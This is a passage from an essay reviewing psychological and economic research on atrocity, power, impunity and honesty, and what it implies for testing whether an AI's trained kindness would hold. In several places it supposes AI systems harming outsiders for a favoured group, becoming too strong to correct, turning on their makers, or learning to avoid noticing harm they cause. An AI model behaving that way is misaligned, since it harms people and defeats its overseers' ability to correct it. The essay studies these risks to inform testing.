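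By that measure, most of the shooters at Józefów do not look morally motivated, at least on the first day. They were bitter about the task, and Browning finds no sign that they took pride in achieving a historic mission. Eichmann, who pressed for deportations when his superior hesitated, seems much more morally motivated. Fiske and Rai may therefore explain the people who plan an atrocity better than those who carry it out reluctantly. An atrocity on that scale needs both, and the planners can do enormous harm through people who only half share their beliefs.

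Bruneau's studies of parochial empathy suggested that strengthening people's care for their own group may make matters worse for outsiders. An AI trained to be devoted to its users, its developer or some admirable cause could likewise come to treat other people as threats to what it cares about. It could still pass many tests of kindness, because its kindness would be real. To find the problem, testers would have to give it a case in which harming an outsider would help the people or cause it was devoted to.

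### People who refused and people who rescued

The men at Józefów had the same orders and the same comrades, but not all of them killed. Browning insists on this point because it means that no one who shot can claim that anybody would have done the same. One difference seems to have been a life outside the group. The lieutenant who refused spoke of his business and also said that he had known many Jews through his work, and none of the others mentioned such contact. But even he led his men to a mass shooting shortly before his transfer to Hamburg, when Trapp was absent and the local security police were giving the orders.

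Some people not only refused to take part but rescued victims. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, drew on interviews with 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 who had not. Rescuers more often remembered parents who had explained why something was wrong instead of hitting them, and who had taught them that moral obligations extend to everybody. These were memories from four decades earlier, and people who know they behaved well may remember their parents more fondly. Still, the findings suggest that upbringing can help produce caring that survives extreme pressure.

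The Oliners also asked what had first moved people to help. Thirty-seven per cent had responded mainly to the suffering of the person in front of them, 11 per cent to a principle such as justice, and 52 per cent to the expectations of a community or authority they respected, such as a church or a resistance network. So the expectations of a group, which kept men shooting at Józefów, also led other people to risk their lives for strangers. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the interviews in 2000 and found that people were much more likely to help if someone had asked them to, so some of those who did nothing might have become rescuers if asked.

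But rescuers were rare. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised more than 28,000 people for saving Jews, out of populations of hundreds of millions. Even if the true number was many times larger, rescuers show only that such caring is possible.

A survey in Afghanistan suggests that mercy towards an enemy may be more common, at least as a belief. In 1999, after twenty years of war, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked Afghans to imagine a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. Sixty-five per cent said they would save his life, and 31 per cent said they would not. When asked about a wounded fighter who had done the same, 63 per cent said they would help him and 33 per cent said they would not. Saying this to an interviewer is far easier than doing it, and some people may have given the answer they thought the Red Cross wanted. But these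 people had good reason to hate, and about two thirds still thought they should spare him. A developer who wanted to copy that norm would also have to make it hold when a commander, or everyone else in the unit, wanted the prisoner dead.

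## Does power make people less caring?

The policemen at Józefów were following orders, whereas Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is about the people who give them. His remark is more relevant to the AI that worries people most, one that has become too strong for anyone to correct.

Powerful people could behave badly for at least three reasons. Power may make them care less about others. They may never have cared much, and power may only remove their need to pretend. Or callous people may want power more than others do, or be better at getting it. That would be a selection effect, a difference caused by who gains power rather than by having it.

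If power makes people less caring, an AI could truly care when it passes every test of caring and still get worse later. If power instead reveals what people were already like, an AI that turned on its makers would never have cared about them, and their tests would have missed this. If rulers seem uncaring mostly because unusual people tend to become rulers, they are a poor guide to what power would do to an AI.

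### What would separate the explanations

All three explanations predict that presidents will look less caring than plumbers, so comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right. An experimenter can rule out selection by tossing a coin to decide who is in charge. Callous people will then be no more common among those in charge than among everyone else, except by chance.

It is harder to tell whether power changes people's character or reveals it. Measuring their character before anyone has power helps. If power only reveals character, it should widen the gap between kind and unkind people, but if it changes character, the kind people should get worse too. An experimenter could also take the power away. Someone who had only stopped pretending to care would then have a reason to start pretending again at once, whereas a real change in values might last.

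Some apparent corruption needs none of these explanations. A reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on the subject objected that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, while a politician who does the same is corrupt. The politician may be no different from the builder, or from how he was before the election. Power also offers larger rewards, so a person whose values never changed might refuse a small bribe but accept a large one.

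### Remembering power and having it

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Half the students had formal powers, such as giving raises or firing people, and the other half had to rely on persuasion. Almost all the students with powers used them. They also thought less of the workers' performance, gave themselves the credit for it, and were less interested in meeting the workers socially. Kipnis suggested that a boss who gets results through threats and rewards comes to believe that the workers do nothing of their own accord, and so deserve little respect.

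Kipnis decided who got the powers, so selection cannot explain the difference. But each group had only 14 students, and modern repeats of the experiment are hard to find.

Many later researchers used a simpler method, called priming. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From power to action*, asked people to recall an experience of power, expecting the memory to make them feel powerful. People primed with high power were more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether acting would help the others or harm them. This suggests that power makes people less restrained in general, including about being generous.

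In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues used the method to test whether power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. They asked 57 students to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who had written about having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of those who had written about being in someone else's power. In a second experiment, 42 students read about a diner who had a bad meal and emailed the friend who had recommended the restaurant, calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend did not. Those primed with power were more likely to assume that the friend would recognise the sarcasm, and the difference was large for this kind of research (*d* = 0.77).

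Twenty teams of researchers later repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people and found a *d* of 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.10. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as a failure. The averages suggest that the original result came from an unusual low-power group. On a seven-point scale of how sincere the message would seem to the friend, that group averaged 4.84. Galinsky's high-power students averaged 3.74, and both groups in the repeat were within a tenth of a point of that. The original low-power group can't have had many more than 20 people, so a few unusual answers would have been enough to move its average.

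The forehead experiment has not replicated much better. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran versions online with American and British participants. Only the online American results leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. Galinsky's percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6.

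When a replication finds a weaker effect, the original researchers often blame the details of how it was run, and sometimes they are right. *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers' reply to a replication of another power-priming study, attributed a weaker result on stereotyping to an unreliable measure and a null result to a change in the instructions. A 2023 meta-analysis of priming in general concluded that the effects are real, but pooling published studies doesn't help much if journals mostly published the ones that found an effect.

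None of this shows that power is harmless. Remembering a term as team captain is a very weak substitute for being able to fire somebody, so a priming experiment that finds no effect is little evidence about how power changes presidents. But many confident statements about how power affects the mind rest on priming experiments, and those statements deserve a lot of skepticism.

In one of the more realistic experiments, described by researchers on an LSE blog, people felt powerful on some working days and not on others, in their own jobs and among their own colleagues. On the powerful days they reported being more abusive towards co-workers, and also said that co-workers had been ruder to them. Comparing each person's powerful days with their other days rules out selection and fixed differences in character as explanations. But the participants were describing their own conduct, and someone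 who feels important may simply notice more slights and remember more quarrels.

### Listening to a stranger's worst experience

The forehead and email experiments tested cognitive empathy, so even a solid result would have been weak evidence about caring. Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) studied feelings instead in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex and asked each to describe an event from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. Beforehand, every student had filled in a questionnaire on how much power they generally had over other people, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want".

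Listeners with a low sense of power felt more distress and compassion the more upset the speaker was. When the speaker's distress was one standard deviation higher, the listener's distress was 0.36 higher and their compassion 0.31 higher. Among listeners with a high sense of power, the speaker's distress had no reliable relationship with either. Their heart rhythm also responded differently. As the speaker became more upset, it showed more of a change that accompanies calming oneself down. Independent raters judged the stories told to high-power listeners to be slightly more intense than those told to low-power listeners, so milder stories don't explain the weaker response.

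The powerful listeners understood the speakers about as well as the other listeners did, though neither group was very accurate. The correlation between how distressed a speaker felt and how distressed the listener thought they were was .22 for high-power listeners and .24 for the rest. But people with a high sense of power were less motivated to get to know their partner, and once Van Kleef and colleagues took this into account, the link between the speaker's distress and the low-power listener's response disappeared.

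The low-power listeners may have been warm partly out of need, since someone who often fails to get their way has more use for a new friend. This reading fits Steven Byrnes's account of sympathy, in which sympathy depends on how important the other person is to the onlooker. Few people are important in this way to someone who needs nobody. An AI that needed nobody would be an extreme case, if it had anything like human sympathy at all.

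However, the study can't show that power caused the difference, because Van Kleef and colleagues measured the students' sense of power rather than assigning it. People who are unmoved by others' feelings may find it easier to get their own way, and so come to feel powerful.

### Leaders who could take the money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), gave people real power on a small scale. In their first experiment, 478 business students in Switzerland played anonymously for money, and 162 of them, chosen at random, became leaders. A leader could accept a standard division of points, give up 10 points so that followers gained 20 each, or take 50 extra points while followers lost 60 in total. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some could also take 150 points while followers lost 180 in total.

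| Followers | Most a leader could take | Loss to each follower from taking the most | Estimated chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 60 points | 39% |
| 3 | 50 points | 20 points | 61% |
| 1 | 150 points | 180 points | 59% |
| 3 | 150 points | 60 points | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, since leaders with more followers or more options made more harmful choices. Power was randomly assigned, so selection can't explain the result, but leaders could have made these choices without caring any less than before. With three followers, each victim lost only a third as much for the same 50 points, and a leader may feel less bad about taking a little from several people than a lot from one. The extra option tripled the potential gain, so leaders had more reason to choose it.

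The model that Bendahan and colleagues propose helps to show what is at issue. In simplified form, a leader who goes beyond what others consider acceptable gets

satisfaction = money gained − guilt per point × points beyond the acceptable limit

and goes on taking as long as each further point brings more money than guilt. They assume that the guilt per point falls as power grows, which would be a change in the person. But suppose that guilt is partly a fixed cost, so that breaking the rule at all feels as bad as losing 80 points. A leader like that refuses to break it for 50 and breaks it for 150, with exactly the same conscience.

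The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the harmful option, and everyone learned the result. All leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the very harmful option.

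For these 72 leaders, the estimated chance of making a harmful choice in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then to 39. For the other leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent, so the rise was not just due to people growing greedier with time. Among leaders who had earlier said that a responsible leader would not make the harmful choice, 81 per cent of those with more power made it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 per cent of those with little power.

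Most of the increase came when leaders were offered the bigger prize. The effect of the earlier step, adding followers, fell just short of statistical significance on its own. This again fits temptation at least as well as it fits leaders becoming less caring. Returning the leaders to their original three options at the end would have helped to separate the two explanations, because leaders who had only been tempted should have gone back to their earlier behaviour.

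Thirteen of the 67 powerful leaders (19 per cent) kept to their stated standard through ten anonymous rounds. This is evidence against the pessimistic view, drawn from Acton, that decent behaviour always gives way to power. However, the stakes were only tens of dollars, and some of the 13 may have cared more about keeping a rule than about the followers.

### Do good people resist?

Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty made fewer harmful choices at the start, but extra power affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. The researchers had expected honest leaders to hold out better as their power grew, which is also what should happen if power reveals character. With 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

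The effect of power on the growth of harmful choices was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone, measured from saliva, as in those with low testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) examined whether narcissism could explain this, particularly feeling entitled and exploiting others. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best score for leadership, but told only half that they would be the boss of a group task, so flattery alone could not account for a difference between the halves. Being boss increased entitlement in people with high testosterone. In both studies the researchers assigned power but not testosterone, so high testosterone may just be a marker of other differences between people, such as an appetite for competition.

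*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) gives the strongest reason to think that power can make some people better. DeCelles and colleagues measured moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves, in 173 working adults and 102 students. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. In the student experiment, participants could take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. After writing about an ordinary day, they took about 6.5 on average, whatever their moral identity. After writing about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and people with a weak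 one less alert to it.

The revelation hypothesis predicts this. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), a review of the field, also suggests that power frees people to express what they are like, so its effects depend on the person. But the student experiment used a remembered experience of power, the method that did so badly in the email study, and it divided only about a hundred people into four groups. The Swiss experiments used real money and real control, so their result deserves more weight where the two disagree about whether good character protects people. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

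### Who wants to be in charge

Bendahan and colleagues say in their introduction that people who are corrupt at heart may well seek power, and that outside the laboratory this is very difficult to separate from the effects of power itself. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by assigning power at random, so they can't measure how large this selection effect is. The high rate of psychopathic traits reported among company staff hints at such an effect, but that figure is shaky, and ordinary employees don't necessarily have power.

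Economists have studied whether dishonest people are more likely to want government jobs. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers, so improbably high results suggested cheating. The students who seemed to cheat more were also more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar study in Denmark but found that the more honest students were more attracted to public service. A dishonest person can gain much more from a government job where bribery is widespread than from one in Denmark. If these results apply to power more generally, the proportion of rulers who are callous from the start depends on whom the position attracts and whom it puts off.

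How people obtain power should matter too. A dictator who fought for the position has survived a contest that favours ruthlessness, unlike a king who inherited his throne. AI developers also select when they train many systems and keep the ones that perform best. If ruthless systems score higher on whatever the developers measure, this selection will favour them even if power has no effect on any individual system.

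### Yudkowsky's evolutionary account

Yudkowsky thinks that power does change people, and he offered an explanation in an October 2008 blog post, *Why Does Power Corrupt?* He imagines a young man who sincerely believes that the tribe's leaders are corrupt and that everyone would be better off without them. His sincerity makes him convincing, and others help him overthrow the leaders. Once in charge, he enjoys power, and it seems only right to him that he should have several wives and that his children should get more of the meat. Men who behaved like this left more descendants than men who never rebelled or who stayed modest after winning, so the tendency spread.

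On this account, the young man can honestly promise not to abuse power because natural selection built a response that stays dormant until he has it. Yudkowsky adds that people corrupted by power are not "evil mutants", and that anyone reading about them probably has the same response. He describes feeling a rush of pleasure at the thought of publishing a one-sided account of a reporter who had treated him unfairly. He says he recognised the feeling and resisted it without much trouble, and he believes others can too.

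This would explain why honesty did not protect against corruption in the Swiss experiment, since an honest person's good intentions would be real but would not control what they did later. The testosterone result also fits loosely. But there is little evidence for the account itself. Yudkowsky concedes that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to bring down anyone who gains too much power, so our ancestors may have had few chances to benefit from being chief.

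Some rival explanations need no special adaptation. One reader suggested that rulers go wrong because the people around them praise every idea they have. Yudkowsky's mechanism should lead to a narrow range of abuses, such as collecting sexual partners and favouring relatives, whereas flattery could make a ruler go wrong in almost any way. The reader thought this showed the value of an official opposition.

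In another 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky drew a practical rule from his account. People should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it seems that the tribe would benefit, because their brains are likely to produce that impression whether or not it is true. He compared this to running on corrupted hardware. The rule is for creatures with this bias. Minds that tended to exaggerate the harm they did to others, and so might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, would need the opposite rule.

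He then applied the argument to what he called a Friendly AI, one whose designers had succeeded in giving it good goals. He held that such an AI would not spontaneously develop a tendency to be corrupted by power, just as its transistors would not start to bleed, because the tendency comes from specific circuits inherited from specific ancestors, and the AI has no such ancestors.

### An unfamiliar trigger

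Nate Soares drew a gloomier conclusion from the same fact about humans in 2022, when he warned of an unfamiliar kind of corruption. If people tend to become less kind when they gain power, an AI's kindness is likely to depend on conditions of its own.

His point about detection is that people have watched rulers go bad for thousands of years, so they know roughly which situations are dangerous. They have invented elections, courts and term limits in response. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. Its behaviour might change when it is running as a million copies, for example, or when it finds that it can no longer understand the people checking its work. These triggers are hypothetical, and the real one, if there is one, might be something no human would think of as power.

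The two arguments concern different kinds of AI, so they are less opposed than they sound. Yudkowsky assumed an AI whose designers had already got its goals right, and asked whether power would corrupt those goals. Soares discussed an AI that had learned something like kindness by being rewarded for nice behaviour, which is much closer to how developers work now. Yudkowsky's inference also depends on corruption being a specific inherited adaptation. If corruption results from flattery and a lack of honest criticism, an AI that kept learning from people's approval could become corrupt without inheriting the tendency. Soares's inference depends on trained kindness having hidden conditions, and on developers not discovering them in testing. He gives reasons to expect hidden conditions, but in 2022 he had no example from an AI.

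Both can be right, because an AI might lack the human weakness for power and have some other weakness instead. Lacking the human weakness would be only slightly reassuring, since it would remove just the danger that people already know how to look for.

Neither argument applies to the leader who refuses 50 points but takes 150. His behaviour requires only a concern for other people that a large enough gain can outweigh, not adaptation or a hidden trigger. Any AI that gave human welfare some weight but also had other goals could behave the same way if the prize were large enough. Developers could test for this by gradually raising the stakes in simulated situations, much as the Swiss experimenters did, and recording where the AI gives in. They would have to make the AI believe that the prize was real, and a more capable AI would be harder to convince.

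## How do people behave when no one can hold them to account?

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king with her help and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and says that nobody wearing one would "stand fast in justice". He doesn't believe this himself, but argues for it because he wants Socrates to refute it.

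The story, known as the ring of Gyges, separates impunity from power over others, because the ring keeps its wearer from being caught but gives him no authority. Glaucon's claim is about everyone, so a single honest wearer would refute it. But anyone who wants caring to be reliable needs to know how much good conduct remains when nobody can detect or punish bad conduct. Researchers have found fairly good substitutes for the ring's invisibility.

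### Ten dollars in a sealed envelope

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum such as $10 with another. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Most people offer about half, perhaps because they want to be fair or because they fear rejection. The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, since the other player has no say. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) compared the two games. More than 85 per cent of people offered at least $4 in the standard ultimatum game, but only about 20 per cent did in the dictator game.

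The experimenter still knew how much each dictator had given. A student might not want to look greedy, or might hope to be invited to another paid experiment. Hoffman and colleagues' 1994 paper is best known for a version of the dictator game that hid the decisions from everybody. Fourteen people took envelopes one at a time. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept any ten pieces of paper, and sealed the other ten in the envelope for a stranger in another room. All the envelopes felt equally thick, and a stranger who received only blank slips couldn't be sure that anyone had been mean.

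Two thirds of the 36 people with money to give kept all of it. Four gave $3 or more, including two who gave half and one who gave $9, an amount used as an example in the instructions. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in such games comes mostly from concern about what other people think.

Another result in the same paper makes that conclusion less certain. In one dictator game, players earned the dictator's role by doing well in a quiz, and the instructions described the task as a sale. Only 4 per cent gave $4 or more and nobody gave half, although the experimenter could see every decision. These gifts were not statistically significantly different from the anonymous ones. Believing that they had earned the money seems to have made people nearly as selfish as secrecy did.

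Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) note in *Hardnose the Dictator* that about 40 per cent of people still shared in a later version of the anonymous game. When they kept the game anonymous and had the dictators earn the money first, almost every dictator kept all of it. So when people share anonymously, it may be partly because they feel the money was never really theirs.

### Choosing not to know

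The envelope experiment also misses weaker caring, because each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at half of their own will keep all ten, even though they care about the stranger. To detect caring of that strength, an experimenter has to make giving cheaper, as *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) did. Its dictators chose between two options, A and B.

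| Choice | Dictator receives | Other person receives (version 1) | Other person receives (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the basic experiment, everyone played version 1 and knew it. Choosing B cost the dictator $1 and gave the other person $4 more, so anyone who valued a stranger's dollar at more than a quarter of their own had reason to choose it. Seventy-four per cent of dictators chose B.

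In a second experiment, a coin toss decided which of the two versions the dictators played. They weren't told the result but could find out for free by clicking a button. About half didn't click. Among those playing version 1, the share who chose fairly fell to 37 per cent, and everyone who hadn't clicked took the $6.

A person who cared about the stranger would have clicked, because the information was free and might have shown that giving up $1 would get the stranger $4 more. Dana and colleagues conclude that many of the fair choices in the basic experiment came from people's dislike of appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. If people don't know that they are hurting anyone, they can take the extra dollar and still think of themselves as fair. This behaviour fits well with Steven Byrnes's account of why people look away from suffering.

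The dictators may have avoided the information only because they didn't want to click or wait. To rule this out, Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, made looking and not looking equally easy by having each dictator open one of two folders. They also hid the choices from the experimenters. When the consequences were plain, 78 per cent of dictators chose fairly, compared with 22 per cent when they could avoid knowing them.

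The 78 per cent is about the same as in the original experiment, so hiding the choices from the experimenters does not seem to have made people less fair. However, there were only 27 dictators, and the secrecy was imperfect. The instructions asked each dictator to write the sum they took on a form and sign it with a university or Social Security number, which might have made a cautious student doubt that the choice was secret.

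*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments with 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Being able to avoid this information reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop Dana and colleagues had reported. Vu and colleagues also found evidence that people were looking for an excuse that would let them keep thinking well of themselves. If developers penalised an AI only for harm it knew about, it could learn to stop checking whether it was causing harm.

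### Lies that nobody can detect

The private die rolls used to study would-be civil servants in India and Denmark also let people lie for money without risk of discovery, by overstating their roll. Researchers can't tell whether any one person is lying, but they know what honest people would report on average.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 429 such experiments with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They put all the results on one scale:

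standardised report = (average report − honest average) ÷ (highest possible report − honest average)

A group of honest people would score 0, and a group in which everyone claimed the top prize would score 1. The average was 0.234. With an ordinary die, that means an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed the top prize. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

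Higher stakes made no difference to how much people lied, although the maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Practice made no difference either, in experiments where people made up to 60 reports. When people reported many coin tosses, fewer than 1 in 20 claimed to have won every time. Even in the countries with the most lying, people gave up about half of the possible gain.

Many cheated a little, though. People reported a 5 more often than chance would predict, so some must have lied without claiming the top prize. They may have thought a 6 would look suspicious, or been reluctant to stray far from the truth. The first explanation would mean that some people guard their reputation even when nobody can check what they say.

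These results are strong evidence against Glaucon's claim, at least for small prizes, but weak evidence about caring. A false report takes money only from a researcher's budget, which few people worry much about. The dice experiments mainly measure people's reluctance to be a liar, or to look like one.

### Diplomats and their parking tickets

For years, police in New York could ticket the cars of United Nations diplomats, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make the diplomats pay. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) reports that diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002, with fines of over $18 million. In late 2002 the city gained the right to remove the diplomatic number plates of persistent offenders, and unpaid violations fell by more than 98 per cent.

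| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Colombia | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The 98 per cent fall in unpaid parking tickets is the best evidence here that accountability matters, but it doesn't show that 98 per cent of diplomats behaved well only when they had to, because the worst offenders account for a great many of the tickets. In 22 of the 149 countries, the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat was 0.0 even before enforcement. Some of these averages are weak evidence of good behaviour, because diplomats from Turkey and Oman parked illegally but paid their fines, and the smallest missions could manage with the two free spaces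 that the UN gave each country. Neither explanation works well for Japan, which had 47 diplomats in New York and almost no unpaid tickets.

Diplomats from countries that rank as more corrupt tended to break the rules more. After adjusting for the size of each mission, Fisman and Miguel estimate that a country as clean as Norway would have about 80 per cent fewer violations than one as corrupt as Nigeria. But the simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only .18, so corruption at home leaves much of the variation unexplained.

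Fisman and Miguel found little evidence that fear of punishment at home explains why some diplomats behaved well. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 relevant stories, most of which were about the parking problem in general rather than the outlet's own diplomats. They also found no sign that early offenders had shorter postings. A former city official who had dealt with the missions recalled that missions rarely, if ever, punished staff for parking tickets.

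The diplomats who obeyed the rules seem to have brought their standards from home, but those standards may have little to do with caring. The most common offence usually involved blocking someone's driveway or the entrance to a business. A Norwegian who looked for a legal space instead may have been thinking of the person who needed to get out, or only of the rule. Byrnes would expect many people to obey only because it is the rule, since what he calls Approval Reward makes them proud of keeping a rule nobody enforces.

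### Lost wallets

Someone who keeps a lost wallet knows that its owner will be worse off. To study honesty, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistant walked up to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, theatre or public office, said he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

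Employees emailed the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. They were more likely to report a wallet with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. They asked members of the public and leading economists to predict the results for the United States.

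| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported in the three countries | Public's average prediction (US) | Economists' average prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

The public expected people to return fewer wallets as the sum grew, and the economists' predictions were only slightly more accurate. Fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain why the predictions were wrong. The money had about the same effect whether or not the building had security cameras or other people were present, and the effect didn't depend on a US state's laws about lost property. People also weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98 per cent of the money was still there.

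Cohn and colleagues explain the results with a model that can be written roughly as

benefit of keeping a wallet = money gained + effort saved − concern for the owner − discomfort at feeling like a thief

More money in a wallet increases the finder's gain, but it also increases the owner's loss and makes keeping the wallet feel more like theft. To measure concern for the owner separately, the researchers left the key out of some wallets, since a key is valuable to the owner but worthless to the finder. In the three countries where they did this, including the key raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. Surveys suggested that the key made no reliable difference to how much keeping the wallet felt like stealing, so this increase is some of the best evidence in this research that people were responding to another person's welfare.

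The difference in reporting rates between wallets with a key and wallets without one doesn't measure how many people cared, because it leaves out anyone who would have reported the wallet either way and anyone who cared about the owner but not enough to write an email. Almost half the people who received a wallet with $13.45 in it never reported it, and at least some of them probably put it in a drawer and forgot about it.

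The employees also had more reason to be honest than the shepherd did. They were at work, dealing with lost property may have been part of their job, and a stranger had seen them take the wallet. Scientific American notes that the experiment can't show what passers-by would do with a wallet they found in the street. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the person who handed the wallet over had just set an example of honesty. Both points might help explain why so many people reported a wallet, but they don't easily explain why more money made people more likely to report one.

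### Pictures of eyes

A sceptic could say that none of these people really felt unobserved. Human ancestors lived in small groups where secrets seldom lasted, so perhaps people can't help behaving as if someone might find out, even when they know that nobody will. For some time, several experiments seemed to provide good evidence for this. People who saw a picture of a pair of eyes behaved more generously, although the picture didn't make them any more likely to be found out.

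Much of this evidence has not held up. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence for the effect in two meta-analyses. According to the British Psychological Society, one combined 26 experiments on how much people gave, and the other combined 27 experiments, with nearly 20,000 participants, on whether they gave anything. *Effect of artificial surveillance cues on reported moral judgment* describes four more experiments, which found no effect on moral judgements either.

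The psychologist Daniel Nettle was an early proponent of the effect. In an experiment with 118 people, Nettle (2013) found that eyes made people more likely to give something but did not raise the average gift. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but thinks it may still be real in some everyday settings, which Northover and colleagues did not include. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments, provides some support for this. It found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. Perhaps a poster above a bicycle rack reminds thieves that someone might really be watching, whereas people in a laboratory cubicle have no such risk to be reminded of.

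These failures provide little evidence about the effects of real surveillance, which plainly changed how diplomats parked. But they make it harder to dismiss anonymous generosity as a reflex, because they remove the main evidence that such a reflex exists. Anonymous generosity could still be a reflex if people feel watched so constantly that a picture adds nothing, but that would be very difficult to test.

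### What remains without surveillance

Critics of the idea that caring can be trained can use these results to argue that much of human kindness depends on being watched. Most people in Hoffman's experiment kept all ten dollars when their choice was secret, and diplomats stopped parking illegally once they faced penalties. Defenders can answer that much good conduct doesn't depend on being watched. People returned most of the wallets that had money in them, most people didn't lie as much as they could have, and some diplomatic missions collected almost no unpaid tickets in five years of immunity.

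The two sides are mostly right about the quantities, but it is harder to tell whether the good conduct that remains comes from caring. Some of it seems to, such as the extra emails about wallets with keys, and the choices of people who could have stayed ignorant but looked anyway and then gave up a dollar. Much of the rest looks like a wish not to be a thief, a liar or an unfair person, which is a concern about oneself and so isn't caring by the definition used here.

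A critic might add that this concern for self-image is only surveillance in another form, which people absorbed as children from the adults who watched them. That may well be true, but developers would be delighted if an AI likewise kept to its training after they stopped watching. Relying on self-image is a problem because people can protect it without behaving any better. Dictators in Dana's experiment did so by not pressing a button that would have shown them how their choice affected the stranger. Someone who valued the stranger's welfare for its own sake would have gained nothing by staying ignorant.

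### Lasting immunity

The largest sums at stake in these studies were $94.15 in a wallet and about $50 for a lie, and people who wouldn't lie or steal for $50 might do so for $50 million. We can't predict the effect of larger stakes from the small range tested, because the results conflict. Larger sums didn't increase lying and made people return more wallets, but the Swiss business students who led groups took more from their followers when the prize tripled. The results may differ because taking money that a game openly offers doesn't feel like stealing, whereas keeping a stranger's wallet does.

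The impunity in most of these studies was also brief. A student makes one secret decision in a cubicle, or tosses a coin sixty times in private, then goes back to friends, teachers and a landlord who will all notice bad behaviour. Any habits of honesty the student brought to the laboratory developed among people like these, who keep reinforcing them, and the experiment interrupts that reinforcement only briefly.

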